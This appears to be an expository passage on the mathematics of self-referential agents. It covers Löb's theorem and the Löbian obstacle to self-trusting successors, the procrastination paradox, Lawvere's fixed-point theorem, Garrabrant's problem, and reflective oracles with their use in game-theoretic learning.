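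The proof is similar to the previous one but counts characters. Deriving B from a proof of A → B and a proof of A takes as many characters as the two proofs together, plus a constant. Proving that a proof of a given length exists also takes characters, and how many depends on the system. The argument that FairBot_k cooperates with itself covers all values of k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k adds roughly log k characters, enough to write k in binary. Because k grows much faster than log k, the proof fits within the search limit once k is large enough.

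Critch assumes a system that can represent every computable function, write k in about log k symbols and use abbreviations. When a proof exists, the system must also be able to prove that it exists, and the length of this second proof must not grow too fast with the length of the first. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the second length to be proportional to the first, but did not establish this for a particular system. Duclaux and colleagues choose a small extension of PA and prove that the second length is at most polynomial in the first. This is sufficient, because any polynomial in log k is eventually smaller than k. They do not use abbreviations, and they have checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

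The copying agent runs forever if it simulates itself. Suppose it instead presses the button when it finds a proof of at most k characters that it will press the button. The theorem also implies that, for large enough k, this agent finds such a proof and presses the button.

No one knows how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, so it is unclear whether any practical program could cooperate in this way. Levine also describes a rival approach, in which each program simulates the other but sometimes acts without simulating, so that the chain of simulations ends.

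### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem helps two agents cooperate, but it also prevents an agent from proving that its own proof system is reliable, meaning that for every P, if P is provable, then P. By the theorem, a system that proved this for every P would prove every P, including 0 = 1.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may act once it has verified some sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable but not that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

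One could let the machine act whenever A is provable, but it may need a statement about all numbers. It can sometimes prove that every instance of such a statement is provable without being able to prove the statement itself. An example is "for every n, n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1".

The difficulty is greater for an agent that replaces itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes an agent with a default action and a component, not fully trusted, that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof that it is at least as good as the default, and the agent follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. A designer can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

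Suppose the agent considers a successor with the same design and proof system. It can prove that the successor will either take its default action or have a proof that its choice is at least as good. To approve the successor without examining each future choice, the agent must infer that what the successor proves is true. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty of justifying this inference. Suppose the system could prove, for each of the successor's possible actions, that if the action is provably at least as good as the default, then it is at least as good. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and so that the default is the worst option.

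### A task postponed forever

A naive repair adds an axiom stating that whatever a successor proves in the same system is true. Löb's theorem shows that the enlarged system is inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show how it could mislead an agent. The agent wants someone to press a button eventually and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same source code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and nobody ever presses the button.

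Without the axiom, the agent cannot justify waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless successors therefore also blocks this mistake, and a good solution has to allow those successors while still blocking the mistake.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way for an agent to approve its successors is to give each one a weaker system. Suppose T0 is a standard theory, T1 adds the axiom that T0 is reliable, T2 adds the axiom that T1 is reliable, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven replacements the agent uses T0, and the sequence has no weaker system for the next successor.

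Fallenstein and Soares consider it more promising to use an infinite upward sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable for a limited class of statements. The class includes claims that something checkable holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can then approve successors indefinitely. "The button gets pressed eventually" does not have this form, because no check up to a fixed time can refute it.

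Weaver instead adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect justification. One may infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse, and the logic drops the rule that every sentence is either true or false. The system proves that all its theorems are assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. A machine could therefore act safely on arithmetical sentences that it proves assertible. Its designers would have to write that permission into its rules, because the machine still cannot infer a sentence from the fact that it is assertible.

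Priest points to a more radical option, a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Some arithmetics of this kind prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P. Löb's proof fails in them because modus ponens, the step from A and "if A then B" to B, is not always valid. But an agent would need modus ponens to get from "P is provable" to P.

All of these responses assume that the agent demands proof, but an agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their own design. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, suggests avoiding the problem by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed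 while the AI it produces becomes more capable.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in a successor's code. The procrastination paradox also arises when agents use probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system to avoid the Löbian obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities, and almost the same paradox occurs there. It can arise whenever an agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough to leave the task to that successor.

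## Agents that respond to every other agent: Lawvere's theorem and reflective oracles

FairBot reads its opponent's source code and responds according to one rule. Many other rules are possible, and a general theory of such agents would ideally include an agent for each rule. A theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969 gives conditions under which no collection of agents can cover every rule.

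### Lawvere's theorem

Let S be a set of agents and T the set of actions available to them, and write a(x) for what agent a does when it meets agent x. Each agent's policy is then a function from S to T. If every function from S to T is the policy of some agent, then every function f from T to T has a fixed point. To prove this, consider the policy that responds to each agent x by applying f to the action x takes when it meets a copy of itself. Some agent a has this policy, so a(x) = f(x(x)) for every agent x. Replacing x with a, as in the diagonal pattern behind the Y combinator, gives a(a) = f(a(a)), so a(a) is a fixed point of f. The proof doesn't require the members of S to be agents, so the theorem holds for any set S that maps onto the set of all functions from S to T.

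If the only actions are "cooperate" and "defect", the function that swaps them has no fixed point, so no set of agents has every policy. One missing policy is to respond to each agent x by doing the opposite of what x does when x meets itself. If we add an agent with this policy, the larger set still lacks some policy. Cantor's theorem, that every set has more subsets than members, follows in the same way, because a subset amounts to a yes-or-no answer for each member and negation has no fixed point.

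Higuchi's *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that the same obstacle arises whenever T has two or more members, since some function then maps every member to a different one. The theorem therefore produces interesting fixed points only in settings that allow fewer functions. The lambda calculus is one such setting, and the entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, lists the calculus's fixed-point combinators among the theorem's positive applications. Allowing only computable policies does not remove the obstacle. If one program could calculate a(x) for all agents a and x and always finish, then the policy of doing the opposite of x(x) would also be computable, but no agent would have it.

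### Garrabrant's problem

Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, restricts policies to continuous functions. Agents choose between two actions and may randomise, so a policy gives each opponent x a number from 0 to 1, the probability of the first action. A small change in the opponent must change this probability only slightly, and a small change in an agent must change its policy only slightly. Garrabrant asks whether there is a space X of agents with a continuous map from X onto the set of all continuous functions from X to [0,1].

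The usual diagonal argument does not rule this out, because it needs a continuous function from [0,1] to itself without a fixed point, and no such function exists. The contrary policy, 1 − x(x), can belong to an agent a as long as a(a) = 1/2. If agents instead chose a point on a circle, the argument would work, because a quarter turn is continuous and moves every point. Garrabrant suggests using the circle as a quick test, since any proposed construction that would work equally well for it must be wrong.

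A positive answer would also connect two of the families of fixed point theorems in Garrabrant's sequence. Brouwer's theorem, the central one in the topological family, states that every continuous function from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point, in any finite number of dimensions. The interval is the one-dimensional ball, so the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow from Lawvere's theorem.

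Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism, a stronger condition that would match agents and policies one to one, continuously in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. With a homeomorphism, the agent a in Lawvere's proof would vary continuously with f, and so would the fixed point a(a). But no method of choosing fixed points is continuous. Szymik's *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (2012) gives a family of functions on the interval from 0 to 3 that shows why. For each t between 0 and 2, the function equals 1 up to x = t, rises steadily to 2 at x = t + 1, and stays there. Its only fixed point is 2 when t is below 1 and 1 when t is above 1, so the fixed point has to jump as t passes 1.

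One commenter on Garrabrant's post objects to requiring continuity. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. The first player should always play heads if the opponent plays heads with probability slightly above 1/2, and always tails if that probability is slightly below. A continuous policy cannot switch that abruptly, so Garrabrant's agents cannot play the game perfectly.

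### A negative answer and what it leaves open

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, argues that no such space X exists. Lawvere's proof constructs the fixed point explicitly from the map between agents and policies. Brouwer's theorem is not constructive in this way, so the map would have to contain the missing information. McCallum describes a mathematical model that contains the map and a continuous function on the interval but no fixed point of that function, which contradicts Lawvere's proof.

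This step fails for the interval because every computable function from an interval to itself has a computable fixed point, although some computable functions on a square have none. If no fraction is a fixed point of f, one can compare f(x) with x at the midpoint, keep the half where they cross, and repeat. This computes a fixed point to any precision, so any model of the kind McCallum uses that contains f also contains a fixed point of f. As written, the proof therefore does not settle Garrabrant's question for agents with two actions. It may still apply to agents with three, since the possible probabilities for three actions form a triangle, which is two-dimensional like the square.

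McCallum also describes a space of agents with two different notions of closeness. Each agent is an uncountably long string of bits. An agent's policy may depend on infinitely many of its own bits, but to any given precision it can respond to only finitely many of its opponent's bits. This asymmetry lets the agents cover all continuous policies, though McCallum concedes that the space may be too large for practical use.

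Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's by changing the logic. They construct a mathematical universe, without the law that every statement is either true or false, in which the natural numbers map onto all functions from the natural numbers to [0,1]. Their construction starts from a sequence discovered by Joseph Miller. If program n computes a number between 0 and 1 from this sequence, and the result does not depend on how the sequence is written down, then that number is the sequence's nth entry.

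### The true FairBot

If every policy belonged to some agent, then for any agent b, some agent a would treat each agent x as x treats b. But a and b might be different agents, so there might still be no agent that cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as the opponent cooperates with it.

Garrabrant therefore posed a stronger problem, about rules that prescribe a policy for each agent. The map from agents to policies is "ubiquitous" if, for every such continuous rule, some agent has the policy that the rule prescribes for it. This resembles the recursion theorem, with agents in place of programs. If the map is ubiquitous, then for every policy there is also an agent that has it, because a rule can prescribe the same policy for all agents.

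Now take the rule that prescribes for each agent a the policy "treat x as x treats a". A ubiquitous map provides an agent F that follows its own prescription, so that F(x) = x(F), where the numbers are probabilities of cooperating. This is the true FairBot. The same method gives an UnfairBot U that does the opposite, with U(x) = 1 − x(U). When they meet:

```
F(U) = U(F)         since F copies its opponent
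     = 1 − F(U)     since U does the opposite
```

Both therefore cooperate with probability 1/2. Without randomisation, their definitions would contradict each other. When the true FairBot meets itself, the equation is F(F) = F(F), which every probability satisfies, so its definition does not determine whether it cooperates. The proof-based FairBot does cooperate with itself, because of Löb's theorem.

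### Reflective oracles

A true FairBot does exist among programs that can consult a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced in *Reflective Oracles*. These programs can flip coins and ask the oracle questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is always yes.
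- If it is below p, the answer is always no.
- If it equals p, the answer may be random, with any probability of yes.

If M might run forever, the oracle treats the unfinished runs as if they had ended in 0 or 1, in some fixed proportion.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that obtains its own source code by quining and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts:

```
M:   ask whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.3
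     if yes, output 0
     if no, output 1
```

If M output 1 with probability above 0.3, the answer would always be yes and M would never output 1. If the probability were below 0.3, the answer would always be no and M would always output 1. So the probability is exactly 0.3, and the oracle answers no with probability 0.3 and yes with probability 0.7. M finishes after one question, whereas the contrary agent that simulated itself ran forever.

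Suppose M instead outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Three probabilities of outputting 1 are then consistent: 0, 0.3 and 1. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different results for the same program.

### Eisenstat's theorems

Eisenstat used reflective oracles to solve a computable version of Garrabrant's problem. The main tool is a lemma that turns any program into a "totalised" version, which finishes with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, each at least as often as the original did. The new program never runs the old one. It asks the oracle whether the old program's probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then flips a coin. On heads it stops, outputting 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails it asks about the midpoint of the half that the answer indicates, and so on. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, it proceeds like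 this:

| Is the probability above… | Answer | Output if it stops here | Chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | no | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | yes | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3/8 | no | 0 | 1/8 |
| 5/16 | no | 0 | 1/16 |
| 9/32 | yes | 1 | 1/32 |

The chances of stopping with output 1 add up to 0.3 in the long run, because the answers are the binary digits of 0.3.

Let the agents be all source codes, and let a(x) be the probability that the totalised version of a outputs 1 when it receives the source code x. Eisenstat's first theorem is that these agents have every policy that a program with the oracle can compute. If a program always outputs 0 or 1, the two probabilities already add up to 1, so totalising cannot raise either of them and the policy stays the same. A program with the oracle can also compute the totalised versions. This is impossible for ordinary computable policies because of the contrary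 policy, but here an agent has that policy and outputs 1 with probability 1/2 when it receives its own source code.

The second theorem uses the recursion theorem to show that the map is ubiquitous for computable rules. Given a rule, let s(a) be a program that carries out the policy the rule prescribes for a. By the recursion theorem, some program a behaves the same as s(a). In earlier examples, two programs could behave the same because both ran forever. Here s(a) always finishes, so a does too, and a has the policy the rule prescribes for it. The true FairBot is therefore an actual program. It determines how its opponent treats it by querying the oracle, one binary digit at a time.

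These policies do not have to be continuous, so the Matching Pennies objection no longer applies. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an agent that finds a best response by asking the oracle one question. If actions 0 and 1 have expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1, the agent takes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks whether that probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better, and it may randomise if they are equal. When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each plays heads with probability 1/2.

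### What the oracle costs

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, using an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions whose values are sets. They combine all the oracle's answer probabilities and the programs' output probabilities into a single point in an infinite-dimensional space. Each point leads to a set of revised points, which can contain more than one because the oracle's answer is unconstrained when a probability equals the threshold. By Kakutani's theorem, some point belongs to its own set of revisions, and that point describes a reflective oracle. Eisenstat uses Lawvere's argument to derive Brouwer's theorem from the existence of reflective oracles, but acknowledges that this is circular, since Kakutani's theorem already includes Brouwer's.

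Fallenstein and colleagues' agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the oracle can determine which one. Each equilibrium of a game results from some reflective oracle. Suppose two drivers will crash unless both keep left or both keep right. With the same source code, the agents both keep left under one oracle and both keep right under another. Under a third, each chooses at random, so they sometimes crash. Their coordination also depends on sharing an oracle, because an oracle's answers are guaranteed only for programs that consult it.

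No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle. If an algorithm could approximate the oracle's answer probabilities, a program could use it to estimate how likely the oracle was to answer yes to "Does this program output 1 with probability above 1/2?" The program could then output 0 if yes seemed more likely than no, and 1 otherwise. Since the program does not randomise, it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and in both cases the oracle's answer would be wrong.

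### Agents that learn about one another

The agents discussed so far know each other's source code. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who begin with only probabilities for each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule as they play. Such players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who hold beliefs about that class.

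It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any belief about which of them the opponent is using. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. But this class works only for one known game. The class of all computable strategies is much wider, but weighing all of them against the evidence is not computable.

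Strategies computable with a reflective oracle avoid this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that Bayesian agents with beliefs about this class also belong to it, so they can have a grain of truth even about agents as powerful as themselves. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) complete the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a single strategy that represents uncertainty about the whole class. To calculate its next probabilities, this strategy needs the probabilities it gave to earlier moves, so it obtains its own source code through the recursion theorem and queries the oracle about itself.

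Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players do not know the game, they may never try the actions from which they would learn about it. The paper therefore has them use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is within any given margin of a best response then approaches 1.

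These strategies can also be limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to the right probabilities. But the program gives no bound on the error of its current estimate, so an agent that has to act by a deadline has no guarantee that the estimate is accurate. The players must also share an oracle, or approximate the same one, and this determines some of what they would otherwise have to learn.

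Agents can reach an equilibrium without cooperating. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect even against exact copies of themselves, because they treat the opponent's action as fixed when they compare their own. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The proof does not guarantee that those beliefs about similarity are correct.

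Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the same idea to pure prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that weighs hypotheses by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. The ordinary version cannot compute its own predictions, but with a reflective oracle the predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it considers. Kusum shows that this helps it learn partial patterns. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary predictor can fail to learn the repetition, although a normalised version succeeds.

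For the reflective predictor, Kusum considers a hypothesis that predicts the repetition and copies the predictor's forecasts for the other bits. The class contains this hypothesis because it contains the predictor. The predictor's total error, on a logarithmic scale, can exceed that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a fixed amount. The two make the same forecasts for the other bits, so all of the excess comes from the repeated bits, and it stays bounded only if the predictor learns the repetition.
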